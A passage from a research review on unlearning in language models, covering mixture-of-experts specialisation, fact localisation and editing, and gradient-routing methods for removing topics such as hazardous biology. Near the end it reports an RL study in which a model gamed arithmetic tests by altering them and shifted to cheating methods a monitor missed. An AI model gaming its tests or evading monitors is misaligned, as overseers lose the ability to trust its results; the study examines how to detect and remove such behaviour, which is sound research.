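Other researchers argue that FlexOlmo's experts are too isolated to work well together. In *MetaMoE*, Jiang, Chen and Pan (2026) criticise how it chooses stand-in documents. The public documents most similar to an owner's data are often near-copies of one another, so the router learns from a narrow sample. They instead choose documents that are similar to the owner's data but different from one another, and include these in each expert's training.

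After the experts are joined, they are tuned together with the router on every owner's stand-ins. This should help the experts cooperate without any owner sharing private documents. But it lets each expert influence all the others, so deleting one no longer removes its data's effects exactly. The privacy guarantee covers what owners send to the developer, not what remains in the model after an owner leaves.

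In *DistMoE*, Singha, Biondi and colleagues (2026) work with models that answer questions about images. They point out that FlexOlmo's experts can produce outputs of very different sizes, so scores from two owners may not be comparable. In their method, each owner uses its own data, and optionally some public data, to add a small adjustment to its finished expert. The adjustment pushes the difference between that expert's outputs and the public expert's towards a standard bell curve.

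Each owner also tunes its own copy of the router embedding for the public expert, and the developer averages these copies, so every owner's data has a small influence on the average. Singha and colleagues say that excluding an expert disables its influence at inference. They claim that data stays with its owner, but they do not claim a formal privacy guarantee.

The table compares what a developer would have to do to remove one owner's data exactly, assuming that no data overlaps and that the developer has kept the separate parts.

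| Design | Parts that several owners influence | Work needed after deleting the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Branch-Train-Merge | None | None |
| BTX | Experts, shared layers and router | Repeat the joint training |
| FlexOlmo, untuned router | None | None |
| FlexOlmo, tuned router | Router | Tune the router again |
| FlexMoRE | None | None |
| BAR | Shared layers and router | Average again and retrain the router |
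| MetaMoE | Experts and router | Repeat the joint tuning |
| DistMoE | Router embedding of the public expert | Average again |

A developer who uses one of the designs that mix experts may have to start again from the owners' data if the separate parts have not been kept, and keeping them takes only storage. It is therefore worth requiring, in any agreement with an owner, that the developer keep the parts for as long as the owner has a right to leave.

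All these designs require data to be assigned to experts before training. Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026), in *EMO*, argue that such fixed domains make a model less flexible and limit its performance, and they train the experts together so that specialities can emerge. That may well produce a better model, but when an owner wants the right to withdraw, the contract already specifies which data is theirs, and joint training gives up the isolation that makes deletion exact.

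## Looking for separable parts in a model trained as a whole

In FlexOlmo, an owner's data stays in one expert because the developer arranged this before training. Most mixture-of-experts models instead train all their experts together on all the data, without assigning subjects to particular experts. These experts do specialise, but rarely in a way that matches a removal request, so a developer usually cannot remove a subject such as chemistry by deleting certain experts.

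### How the router learns

For each token, the router of a jointly trained model gives expert i the weight

p_i = exp(r_i · x) / Σ_j exp(r_j · x)

where x is the token's vector and r_i is the expert's router embedding, as in FlexOlmo. The model runs only the few experts with the largest weights. If giving expert 5 more weight would have improved the prediction of the next word, the gradient changes r_5 so that similar tokens score higher for expert 5 in future. The experts that the router did not pick learn nothing from that token.

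This process can feed on itself. An expert that gets more tokens early in training improves faster, so the router sends it even more, and the other experts hardly train. Developers prevent this with a load-balancing loss. Wang and colleagues, who trained the EMO model, give its usual form:

L = n Σ f_i P_i

Here n is the number of experts, f_i is the share of tokens that go to expert i, and P_i is the expert's average weight over all tokens. Suppose there are four experts and the router picks one per token. An even split gives L = 4 × 4 × (¼ × ¼) = 1, while sending every token to one expert with full weight gives L = 4. Training adds a small multiple of L to the prediction error, which pushes the router towards an even split.

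The load-balancing loss can work against specialisation by subject. According to Wang and colleagues, developers usually calculate it over only a few documents at a time to reduce communication between machines. If those documents are a chemistry textbook and two football reports, the loss rewards the router for spreading the chemistry tokens over all the experts. Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) make the same argument in *RouterInterp*. They add that two subjects that rarely occur together can share an expert without interfering with each other, so training may favour experts that each cover several unrelated subjects.

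### Routing by token in the models of 2024

The simplest way to measure specialisation is to run texts on different subjects through the model and count how often the router picks each expert. *Mixtral of Experts* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2024) reports these counts for Mixtral, which has eight experts in each of its 32 layers and uses two per token in each layer. At the first, middle and last layers, the router picked experts in very similar proportions for physics and mathematics papers, biology abstracts and philosophy papers. The proportions were slightly different only for a set of computer-generated maths problems.

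They did find routing patterns tied to the form of the text. The router often sent the word "self" in Python code to the same expert, and in the first and last layers it always sent code indentation to the same experts. In the middle layer, two consecutive tokens had the same first-choice expert 24–28% of the time, about twice the 12.5% expected by chance.

*OpenMoE* (2024) reports a stronger version of this for a family of models with 32 experts per layer. The router sent the fragment "ed" to the same few experts whatever word it belonged to. One expert received "can", "will" and "would", and another received "have", "has" and "had". Expert 21 seemed to specialise in maths and code, but it also received a disproportionately large share of equals signs and line breaks, which are common in both. Routing of such tokens hardly changed between checkpoints, even after the developers cut the share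 of code in the training data from about 52% to 20%. The experts did specialise by natural language, although different languages also use different tokens. Simplified and traditional Chinese, for example, tended to go to the same two experts.

DeepSeek-MoE routed tokens in the same way, but Mixtral did not. *OpenMoE* says this is likely because Mixtral's developers started from an ordinary language model that already represented meaning, while the other two models learned to route from scratch.

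Topic and vocabulary are hard to separate because different subjects use different words. In *OLMoE* (2024), one of the experts that handled the most book tokens specialised in words for family members, which are far more common in novels than in scientific papers. *Towards an empirical understanding of MoE design choices* (2024) found weak topic specialisation when the router assigned whole sequences to experts, and none when it assigned tokens individually.

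### Later evidence of finer specialisation

More recent studies show that context also affects routing. *Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models* (2025) compared pairs of sentences that share a word. The router picked fewer of the same experts for both sentences when the word's sense differed than when it was the same. This held for both Mixtral and DeepSeek's model, and the difference was larger in the middle layers. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) describes a model with 8,192 experts, in which 86% of the experts that processed the word "bank" differed between a river context and a financial one.

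An expert can run without adding much to the output, so researchers have also looked beyond how often the router picks each one. *What Gets Activated* (2026) distinguishes "domain experts", which the router picks unusually often for a subject, from "driver experts", which affect the model's performance on that subject when they are perturbed. A developer who wants to delete a capability needs to identify the driver experts.

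Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE Interprets MoE*, measured contributions directly in Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 128 experts per layer and uses eight per token. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's output as a combination of a few features from a very large set. Ideally, each feature stands for one recognisable thing, such as an import statement in Java. The layer's output is a weighted sum of expert outputs, so the strength of an active feature splits exactly between the experts:

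f_i = Σ_j g_j (w_i · u_j) + b_i

Here g_j is the router's weight for expert j, u_j is that expert's output, and w_i and b_i are the autoencoder's parameters for feature i. In layer 30, the expert with the largest weight had 23% of the total weight on average, but the expert that contributed most to a feature made 51% of the positive contributions to it. Counting the router's choices would therefore understate how specialised the experts are.

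Zhuo and colleagues define an expert as dominating a feature if it accounts for at least 20% of the contributions on average. In each of the three layers they studied, more than half of the million or so features had exactly one dominant expert. They then asked a language model to describe the features. Of those that expert 50 dominated, 86.7% concerned Java development, compared with 1.9% of a random sample from the other experts. Another expert handled geometry, and a third handled front-end web code.

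These specialities are much narrower than "code" or "maths", and each broad subject is spread across many experts. Of the 128 experts in layer 30, 28 handled computing and 20 handled mathematics and reasoning. Another 36 handled things that are not subjects, such as punctuation, languages and names. Some experts also mix unrelated subjects. Expert 72 covers both algorithms and physical exercise, so deleting it to remove one would damage the model's knowledge of the other.

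Lasy and colleagues found much more of this mixing. For each expert in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, they picked the 20 autoencoder features that best predicted when the router would choose it, then sorted the features of all the experts into about 50 clusters by meaning. An expert's 20 features fell into 11.3 clusters on average, where one cluster would mean a single subject and random assignment would give about 16.6. The average for OLMoE was similar, at 10.8. Lasy and colleagues also repeated Mixtral's test on texts from different sources and found that each expert received about the same share of the tokens whatever the source.

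The two studies disagree partly because they measured different things. Lasy and colleagues looked at which tokens reach an expert, while Zhuo and colleagues looked at what the expert contributes when processing them. An expert could receive many kinds of tokens but contribute strongly on only a few. The studies also used different models, so the disagreement may not be about experts in general.

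*The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) describes experts as specialists in narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, the typesetting language of most mathematical papers. Tests of 12 models for 58 concepts found that single neurons inside experts match single concepts better than neurons in ordinary networks do. This makes experts easier to interpret, but not easier to match to a removal request. Deleting the bracket expert would make the model worse at handling papers in every field that uses LaTeX, without removing any field's knowledge.

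Do, Le and Tran (2026), in *Do Domain-specific Experts exist in MoE-based LLMs?*, report the most direct evidence for experts that specialise in a subject. In each of ten models, they looked for the expert that the router most often picked for maths questions and that mostly processed the important words in them. They then tripled the router's weight for that expert. Accuracy on a sample of maths questions rose in all ten models, by between 3% and 45%. This shows that the chosen expert contributes to maths, but someone deleting it would also need to know whether the other experts can do maths without it, which this result doesn't show.

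### Pretraining that groups experts by domain

*The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026) concludes that developers should not expect routing to follow human categories unless they add an explicit objective. Several groups have now added such an objective.

*Expert Divergence Learning for MoE-based Language Models* (2026) adds a loss during pretraining that pushes the router to use different experts for texts with different subject labels, drawn from either three broad subjects or 49 narrow ones. The resulting models did better than ordinary ones at every size tested, and the gain grew with size. In *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers* (2026), ordinary training and load-balanced training both spread each task across many experts. Adding a loss that rewarded matching tasks to experts sent each task mainly to one expert, with about the same accuracy.

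EMO needs no labels because it relies on the tokens of one document usually concerning the same subject. For each document, the router averages its weights over all the tokens and takes the highest-scoring experts as a pool. It then picks each token's eight experts from that pool. Different documents can use different pools, and documents on similar subjects come to use similar ones. Wang and colleagues also calculate the load-balancing loss over many documents at once, so that it spreads the work across subjects and not within each document.

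EMO and an ordinary model with the same architecture were each trained on a trillion tokens. With all 128 experts available, EMO does slightly worse than the ordinary model on four of five sets of tests.

| Test | Ordinary model | EMO |
|---|---|---|
| Nine multiple-choice tests | 63.9 | 63.1 |
| Five tests with written answers | 59.7 | 57.9 |
| School and university exams (MMLU) | 42.4 | 42.8 |
| Harder exams (MMLU-Pro) | 19.3 | 18.5 |
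| School maths problems (GSM8K) | 13.9 | 12.0 |

When the developer kept only the 32 of 128 experts most relevant to a subject, EMO lost about one percentage point on the exams and the ordinary model lost more than ten. With 16 experts, EMO lost about 3 points and the ordinary model about 15. As few as five example questions were enough to choose the experts. When Wang and colleagues clustered tokens by the experts that handled them, EMO's clusters had themes such as health or US politics, while the ordinary model's clusters were for categories such as prepositions and definite articles.

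They suggest that a developer could switch off the experts associated with gambling or adult content in an application for children. But their experiments tested which experts are sufficient for a subject, and removal depends on which are necessary. If 32 experts can answer biology questions almost as well as the whole model, the other 96 might still answer many of those questions. A removal test would delete the 32 biology experts and check that the remaining 96 fail at biology but can still do everything else.

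EMO's training gives some reason to expect that removing a subject's experts will leave some knowledge of that subject behind. The developers choose each document's pool size at random, from 8 to 127 experts, so that the model works with subsets of any size. The average pool therefore has about 67 experts, more than half of the total, and a biology paper with a large pool can teach biology to experts that mostly handle other subjects. A developer who cared more about removal than flexibility could use small pools throughout, though this would probably reduce accuracy somewhat.

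Developers also cannot easily add this structure later. When Wang and colleagues applied the same objective to an ordinary pretrained model, the model became somewhat more modular, but training with pools from the start worked best.

### Why deleting an expert does not remove data

Suppose a jointly trained model's training data included a newspaper's archive, and a developer finds that one expert in each layer handles most news. Deleting those experts would remove some of what the model learned from the archive, but the archive also affected the rest of the model.

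Each article updated every expert that handled any of its tokens. If a layer's router picked eight of 128 experts at random for each token, a given expert would have a 15 in 16 chance of missing any one token and a (15/16)^100, or about 0.2%, chance of missing all 100 tokens of a paragraph. A single paragraph would therefore reach almost every expert. Real routing is more concentrated, but an article also contains names, punctuation and dates, which go to experts that specialize in them.

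Training on the article also updated the attention layers, the token vectors and the router, which all texts share. Even experts that never processed a word of the archive therefore learned from it indirectly, because it changed their inputs and which tokens the router sent them. If news fills up some experts, the load-balancing loss also pushes other texts towards the rest.

Deleting the news experts doesn't produce a model from the same distribution as training without the archive. EMO has the same problem because its pools restrict only which experts a document uses, and every document still trains the shared layers. Deleting experts from a jointly trained model is at best approximate unlearning, and the developer has to test how much of the data's influence it removed.

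### Unlearning with moving routes

Ordinary unlearning methods also behave oddly in these models. A developer typically fine-tunes the model to do badly on the forget set while still doing well on the retain set. *SEUF* (2024) tracked which experts the router chose during this process. As unlearning went on, the router began sending the forget set to different experts. The loss on the forget set suggested that the model had forgotten, but the experts that held the knowledge were largely unchanged. The updates instead changed experts that had little to do with the topic, and the model got much worse at everything else.

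Freezing the router doesn't prevent this. The router in layer 10 chooses experts based on the output of layer 9, so if unlearning changes an expert in layer 9, the choices in layer 10 can change even though the router's parameters have not. *GRIP* (2026) calls this "expert selection shift" and constrains changes to the router so that its choices stay stable while any standard unlearning method runs.

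*Routing-Aware Expert Calibration for Machine Unlearning in Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2026) reports that a single expert, even the one most involved in a topic, doesn't give enough capacity for unlearning when the knowledge is spread over several, as the studies of specialisation suggest it usually is. The paper also points out that the training signal protecting an expert's other abilities grows with the number of retained tokens that reach it. An expert that receives 20% of the forget set's tokens and 0.5% of the retain set's gets a strong push to forget and almost no push to preserve anything, so its other knowledge is at risk.

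The method, TRACE, selects several experts that matter most for the forget set and gives more weight to the retained text that uses them. In tests of removing hazardous knowledge and the content of books, it balanced forgetting and general ability better than methods without this reweighting. It is still approximate unlearning, with no guarantee about what information remains in the other experts.

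### Where a fact is stored and where to edit it

Many language models have one large feed-forward network in each layer instead of experts. Researchers have tried to find the parameters that hold a particular fact in these models, an approach called localisation. If it worked well enough, a developer could train a model in the ordinary way and, when a request arrives, find the parameters to remove.

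The best-known method is causal tracing. Given the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. The researcher adds random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", and the probability falls to 0.001. They then rerun the noisy prompt but restore the vectors from the clean run at one layer. If the probability recovers, the vectors at that layer carried the fact. The score is the share of the lost probability that returns, so a recovery to 0.46 scores about 0.5.

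In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether this score shows where to change a fact. They took 652 facts that GPT-J recalled correctly and used the editing method ROME to replace each with a false one, changing the weights of one feed-forward layer. They repeated this at nine layers and measured how far each edit raised the probability of the false answer, as a share of the largest possible rise.

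Edits did not work best in the layer that tracing identified, although they should if that layer stores the fact. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits, the correlation between the tracing score and the success of the edit was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing score raised this to 94.8%. Many facts seemed to be stored outside layers 4 to 9, where editing methods usually work, yet edits within that range still changed them.

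ROME scored above 96% at every layer but the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other goals. The goal closest to removal was to make the correct answer less likely without putting another in its place. Across all the combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average. Although that left much to explain, tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points.

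They hypothesise that information builds up over many layers, so an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute. If so, a successful edit doesn't remove the original fact, which could still be in the layers that the editor never touched. Consistent with this, *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (Xie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) found that models scoring almost perfectly on the usual tests of editing were still prone to produce the original fact.

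Hase and colleagues tested short factual prompts on two fairly small models and measured success by whether the answer changed. Someone removing data cares more about whether the old answer can come back.

### Editing the layers that look facts up

Guo, Syed and colleagues tested this directly in *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024, published at ICML 2025). They argue that localisation can help if it targets the right components. Causal tracing measures a component's effect on the final answer, so it tends to find the parts that turn knowledge into an answer. Earlier work on how models recall facts suggests that some middle layers look up what the model knows about a subject, and later layers then extract the piece needed to answer the question. Editing the later step could stop the model from answering when asked in one way but leave the knowledge in place.

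They used three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and a list of 1,567 athletes who play basketball, baseball or American football. To find the lookup layers, they trained simple classifiers to predict an athlete's sport from the model's internal activity after each layer. The classifiers' accuracy rises sharply over the few layers that add the information. For a second set of facts, which don't fall into a few categories, they traced which feed-forward layers supplied the parts that produce the answer.

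They then fine-tuned only the chosen components to change which sport the model associated with 16 or 64 athletes. They also trained the model to keep its other facts and to predict ordinary text. Apart from the baselines that trained the whole model or all of its feed-forward layers, each method trained the same number of parameters, so the lookup layers had no advantage in size.

An edit could succeed on questions worded as in training without changing much inside the model, so they also asked multiple-choice questions. Only the edits to lookup layers carried over to these questions to a meaningful degree, with accuracy on the new answers more than 40% higher than with any other method.

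The relearning test is more relevant to removal. Guo and colleagues retrained each edited model on the true sports of half of the edited athletes, then asked about the other half. If the edit had erased the facts, learning about one athlete should not help with another. Up to 63% of the forgotten information came back when the edited components had been chosen by causal tracing, compared with about 20% when the edits targeted the lookup layers. Classifiers trained on the models' internal activity could also still read the original sport from the early layers almost perfectly after edits guided by causal tracing.

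This is consistent with the 2023 result, since Guo and colleagues also found that editing the locations identified by causal tracing was often no better than updating the whole model, and sometimes worse. They add that another kind of localisation can make a difference when the test is whether the fact returns.

The gap between 63% and 20% after relearning comes only from the task that used small groups of athletes, and 20% is still well above zero. When the researchers changed every athlete in one sport, most methods did about equally well. Relearning was not a fair test there, because a model retrained on half the players can reasonably guess that the rest play the same sport. On the more varied facts, relearning recovered little, whichever method was used.

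The method would also be hard to apply to most removal requests. Guo and colleagues had a list of the facts, a small set of possible answers and a rough theory of how models recall facts of this type. Someone asked to remove virology, or everything learned from one newspaper, would have none of these. A model also learns much from a newspaper besides facts about named subjects.

### How much different abilities share

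Setting weights to zero is another way to see how separable a model's abilities are. Guo and colleagues trained masks that zeroed chosen weights and left the rest unchanged. For the same number of deleted weights, masks in the lookup layers again made the deleted knowledge harder to recover. Masks guided by causal tracing, or free to use the whole model, removed more of the parts that extract answers. Many facts use the same extraction parts, so deleting those parts can damage unrelated facts while leaving the targeted knowledge in the model.

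Wang and colleagues found similar results on a larger scale when they deleted experts. Their ordinary model lost more than ten points on a subject when they kept only the 32 experts most relevant to it and deleted the other 96. A more elaborate selection method did better when it kept many experts, but its accuracy still fell sharply when it kept few. The ordinary model used its experts in similar proportions for most pairs of the 24 kinds of web page they compared, with a similarity above 0.6 on a scale where 1 means identical use. In EMO, the similarity was mostly below 0.4, particularly in later layers. Abilities in an ordinary model overlap so much that deleting the experts for one subject would probably damage several others.

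None of these studies gives a complete account of how a model works, which would show which parameters carry a topic and what else those parameters do. Anthropic has trained its model Claude to translate its internal activity into readable text, and reports that such techniques make it easier to detect unsafe behaviour or dishonest reasoning.

Such tools might reveal that a model still represents a topic it was meant to have forgotten, but they don't tell the developer which parameters to delete. The alternative is to choose those parameters before training and steer what the model learns about the topic into them, as gradient routing does.

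## Confining a capability to chosen parameters during training

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) introduced this method in *Gradient Routing*. The developer reserves some parameters for a topic and labels some of the documents about it. During training, the labelled documents may change only the reserved parameters. The developer can then remove the topic by ablating those parameters (deleting them or setting them to zero).

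### How the masks work

Suppose a developer wants to be able to remove virology from a language model, and reserves 80 neurons in each of its first eight layers. Every document runs through the whole network, including the reserved neurons, and the training algorithm calculates the gradients as usual. It then updates each weight w_j by

w_j ← w_j − η m_j(x) g_j(x)

where x is the document, g_j(x) is the gradient for that weight, η is the step size and m_j(x) is the mask. The mask is 0 when x has a virology label and w_j lies outside the reserved part, and 1 in all other cases. A labelled virology paper therefore changes only the reserved weights, while an unlabelled document changes every weight.

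Cloud and colleagues apply their masks slightly earlier, while the error signal is still travelling backwards through the network. Let v be the output of a neuron, and let u stand for each value that the network calculates directly from v. The masked gradient at v is

G_v = Σ_u α_(v,u) G_u (∂u/∂v)

where G_u is the masked gradient at u, and α_(v,u) is a number that the developer chooses for each document or token. If every α is 1, this is ordinary training. Setting an α to 0 stops the signal between u and v, and a negative α makes the affected weights learn the opposite of what the document would have taught them. The masks affect only learning, so the model's predictions during training still use all its neurons.

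### The original experiments

Cloud and colleagues began with a small network that compresses pictures of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and then redraws them. They routed the digits 0 to 4 to one half of the 32 numbers and the digits 5 to 9 to the other half. Another network that was given only the second half could redraw 5 to 9, but drew almost the same image for every digit from 0 to 4. Without routing, even a network trained only on 0 to 4 can redraw the other digits well, because all digits consist of similar strokes.

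They next trained a language model with 28 million parameters on simple children's stories. The forget set was every story that mentioned forests, trees or woodland, about a fifth of the data. They added new neurons to some layers and routed the training updates from the forget stories to them. For some words in those stories, they also gave the original neurons a negative learning rate. After training, they deleted the new neurons and briefly fine-tuned the model on the other stories to repair the damage from the deletion.

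Researchers varied the share of forget stories that carried a label and treated the unlabelled ones as ordinary stories. Whenever some labels were missing, gradient routing removed more than filtering, which means training a new model without the labelled stories. This was still true after they retrained each model on 64 forget stories. With complete labels, filtering withstood the retraining best, and gradient routing did only about as well as RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), a method that fine-tunes a finished model to scramble its internal representations of the forget set. Gradient routing also made the model worse at the other stories, and this harm grew with the amount of text routed.

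In the largest model in the study, which had 700 million parameters, the researchers routed only 20 words and word fragments, such as "virus", "genome" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. They measured the model's prediction error on ordinary web text and on biology text from WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge.

| Text | Rise in error after ablation | Rise in error after repair and retraining on virology |
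|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology | 1.69 | 0.18 |
| The same, without the 20 routed words | 1.64 | 0.17 |
| Ordinary web text | 1.94 | 0.03 |

Ablation alone damaged general ability even more than virology. The last column shows the error after 32 steps of fine-tuning on web text and up to 20 steps of retraining on two documents of hazardous biology. By then the model had nearly regained its general ability but was still worse at biology, including on words the researchers had not routed. The remaining gap is about a tenth of the original damage, and a determined person would use far more than two documents. The result is therefore good evidence of some localisation but weak evidence of secure removal.

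### Absorption

Routing 20 words affected the model's handling of other virology words too. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption. When a developer routes some of the data on a topic, the model tends to learn related, unrouted data in the reserved parameters too. In another test, they trained a model with 303 million parameters and routed the word "California" to one of the numbers that its layers pass to one another. After training, the words most closely tied to that number included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which they had not routed.

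The proposed explanation starts with the labelled documents, which create useful features in the reserved neurons. These neurons are also active when the model reads an unlabelled document on the same topic, so they help predict its words. The model then makes smaller errors on that document, which lead to smaller updates to all the other weights.

The size of this effect follows from the usual training rule for language models, which pushes up the score of the correct next word in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that word. If an unlabelled paper continues with "capsid" and the shared neurons alone give that word a probability of 0.1, the push is 0.9. If the reserved neurons have raised the probability to 0.9, the push is only 0.1, so training does much less to make the shared neurons predict the word.

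Absorption therefore requires the reserved neurons to be active on unlabelled text. DEMix, the earlier design with one expert per domain, runs only one expert per layer for each document. An unlabelled forest story went to the expert for ordinary stories, which learned it while the forest expert was inactive. When Cloud and colleagues deleted DEMix's forest expert, the model got worse at forest stories only if every forest story had been labelled.

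Absorption is the main reason to prefer routing to filtering, because a developer who could label every document on a topic could leave those documents out.

### Selective Gradient Masking

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) refined the method into Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM). SGTM calculates all the gradients normally, then sets some of them to zero just before the update, as in the first formula above. The 2024 version instead blocks the error signal inside the network, which changes what the earlier layers learn. It also lets labelled documents update some weights outside the reserved part, because the block does not cover the final set of weights in each layer. SGTM masks every layer and reserves attention heads as well as neurons.

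It also sorts documents into three groups instead of two.

| Document | Reserved parameters while the model reads it | Parameters that learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the topic | On | Reserved only |
| Label uncertain | On | All |
| Clearly about something else | Off | Shared only |

The last group trains the model to work without its reserved parameters, so that ablating them disrupts it less. The 2024 version had to repair the model after ablation.

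### Removing biology from a Wikipedia model

Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million parameters on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. They reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer for biology. The labels came from Wikipedia's own topic classifier, which scores whole articles, so an article on medicine or farming could contain plenty of unlabelled biology.

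The paper compares SGTM with two models trained on filtered data. A weak filter left out only the biology articles, and a strict one also left out medicine, chemistry and earth science. The paper converts each model's error into the amount of computation an ordinary model of this kind needs to reach the same error. In the table, 100% means a model does as well as the ordinary one, and 33% means it does only as well as an ordinary model trained with a third of the computation.

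| Model | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and earth science | Culture, geography and history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 4–5% | 93% | 110% |
| Strict filter | 4–5% | 33% | 115% |
| SGTM after ablation | 1% | 62% | 95% |

The filtered models exceed 100% on general subjects because they spent the same number of training steps on the remaining articles. SGTM removed the most biology, but all three models lost nearly all of it. On the neighbouring sciences, SGTM did much better than the strict filter and much worse than the weak one. Absorption probably explains part of why it trailed the weak filter, since much of what a medical article teaches resembles biology and would have gone into the reserved parameters.

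Shilov and colleagues emphasise a different comparison, in which they stop each training run when the models are equally good at the neighbouring sciences. At that point, the SGTM model is worse at biology than either filtered model. This fairly measures how well a method separates two subjects. But a developer with a fixed budget gets the finished models in the table, and one who values medicine might well accept the weak filter's few extra points on biology.

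They then tested how much biology text it would take to bring the knowledge back. They fine-tuned each model on an even mixture of biology and other articles until it matched the ordinary model's error on biology. The RMU model needed 50 steps, or about 13 million tokens of biology, and the SGTM model needed 350 steps, or about 92 million, which is the sevenfold improvement they report. The whole training set contained about 137 million tokens of biology, so restoring the subject in the SGTM model took about two thirds as much biology text as the original training.

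SGTM's gain is only over RMU. The strict filter also took 350 steps and the weak one 325, so SGTM was about as hard to reverse as a model that had never trained on the labelled articles. SGTM's error on biology initially fell faster than the weak filter's when both started with the same general ability, which suggests that ablation had removed some of the knowledge only superficially. The token counts probably don't carry over to other subjects and models. *DETER* (2026) reports that a filtered model with about a billion parameters recovered its medical knowledge after only 0.10 million tokens.

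### What happens when the labels are wrong

Wikipedia's true labels are unknown, so Shilov and colleagues also built a dataset in which they knew every label. They translated children's stories into Spanish, trained a model with 64 million parameters on both languages, and tried to remove Spanish. They then hid the labels of some of the Spanish stories.

With perfect labels, filtering removed Spanish slightly better than SGTM. When even a few Spanish stories were unlabelled, the filtered model learned a good deal of Spanish from them, and SGTM removed more. When the researchers also mislabelled some English stories as Spanish, SGTM still removed more Spanish across nearly the whole range of errors, except when the labels caught every Spanish story. The SGTM model's English was usually a little worse than the filtered model's. With 1% of the Spanish unlabelled, its English was about as good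 as the filtered model's had been 80% of the way through training.

The researchers measured leakage, meaning how much of the unlabelled Spanish reached the shared parameters. In one run, 20% of the Spanish stories, or 144 million tokens, had no label. After ablation, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on all the English and only 965,000 tokens of Spanish, which puts leakage at about 0.7%. A filtered model has 100% leakage by definition, because it trains normally on any document the filter misses. Leakage fell as model size increased from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

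To see whether absorption caused this, Shilov and colleagues checked which weights Spanish text would change without masking. It changed the reserved weights much more than English text did, as absorption predicts. Spanish and English text changed the shared weights by nearly the same amount, so the evidence there is less clear. The researchers suspect that the direction of those changes matters more than their size, but did not test this.

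These mistakes were random, but real labelling errors often follow a pattern. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied such a case in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*. They used reinforcement learning to train a model with 8 billion parameters on arithmetic puzzles, rewarding it when its answer passed a test. The model also had to write out the test, so it could cheat by changing it. An automatic monitor caught one way of cheating and missed two others.

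When the researchers penalised the cheating that the monitor caught, the model switched to an undetected method in about 26% of its attempts. They then tried routing, with two small sets of new neurons on top of the frozen model. Attempts that the monitor flagged changed only one set, which the researchers deleted after training. Cheating fell to almost zero, and the model solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than before the reinforcement learning. Training did not penalise the detected method, so it did not push the model towards the undetected ones. Absorption in the language models is different, because the unlabelled text is in the training data whether or not the model has learned the topic. A developer can't assume that reserved parameters will absorb virology papers that a classifier misses for a systematic reason, such as being in another language.

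### Larger models

The models in the 2024 and 2025 studies were tiny by current standards. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to 5 billion parameters. Their method, GRAM, adds a small module to each layer for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. The purpose is to serve one model with different modules switched on for different users, so that, for example, a vaccine laboratory could use the virology module but the public could not.

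When the model trains on a virology paper, the shared network and the virology module both run. The paper always updates the module, but it updates the shared network only with a probability that the developer sets. The model sometimes processes general text with a randomly chosen module switched on, so that the shared network learns to work with or without one.

A GRAM model with 800 million parameters came close to matching five separately filtered models, one for each of the four subjects and one with none of them, using a fifth of the training computation. Its results stayed close to those of filtering at every size from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Ablation also removed more knowledge from larger models, measured against an ordinary model. Roland and colleagues think small models mostly learn general language skills, which help with any subject, while large ones learn more that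 is specific to virology. They trained only one model of each kind at 2 and 5 billion parameters, so the upper end of this trend is less certain.

A simpler design trains a model on general text only, freezes it, and then trains a separate LoRA adapter for each subject. With complete labels, this did about as well as GRAM. With only half of the training data labelled, GRAM removed the subjects more thoroughly. Without its modules, a 400-million-parameter GRAM model did only as well on the four subjects as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training, compared with 85% for both filtering and adapters. GRAM's modules also worked better than the adapters when several were switched on at once. A developer with reliable labels who needs only one subject per user could therefore choose the adapters, which are easier to build.

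*LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) continued training models with 1 and 7 billion parameters on text that included personal details of 1,200 invented people. The researchers split the people into six groups and let each group's text change only its own random 5% of the maskable weights. The models did about as well on most general tests as models trained on the same text without masks. Ordinary unlearning methods mostly changed the wrong weights, which is consistent with the poor record of localisation after training. When a simple method was told which weights to change, it erased the details, and the erasure withstood attempts to bring them back. Invented people are an easy case, though, because nothing else in the training data depends on knowing their phone numbers.

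### Absorption rules out an exact guarantee

These methods all give approximate unlearning without a proven bound, rather than exact unlearning. The forget set shapes the reserved neurons, which influence the gradients for the shared weights. Deleting the neurons afterwards doesn't undo this indirect effect, just as deleting an expert from a fine-tuned mixture doesn't.

Absorption depends on this indirect effect, because reserved neurons can keep the shared weights from learning virology only by changing what those weights learn. The adapter design avoids the effect because the shared model is finished before any adapter exists. If the labels are complete, deleting an adapter leaves exactly the model that the developer would have had without that subject. But the frozen model has already learned whatever the labels missed. The developer therefore has to choose between adapters, whose guarantee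 depends on perfect labels, and absorption, which tolerates bad labels but offers no guarantee.

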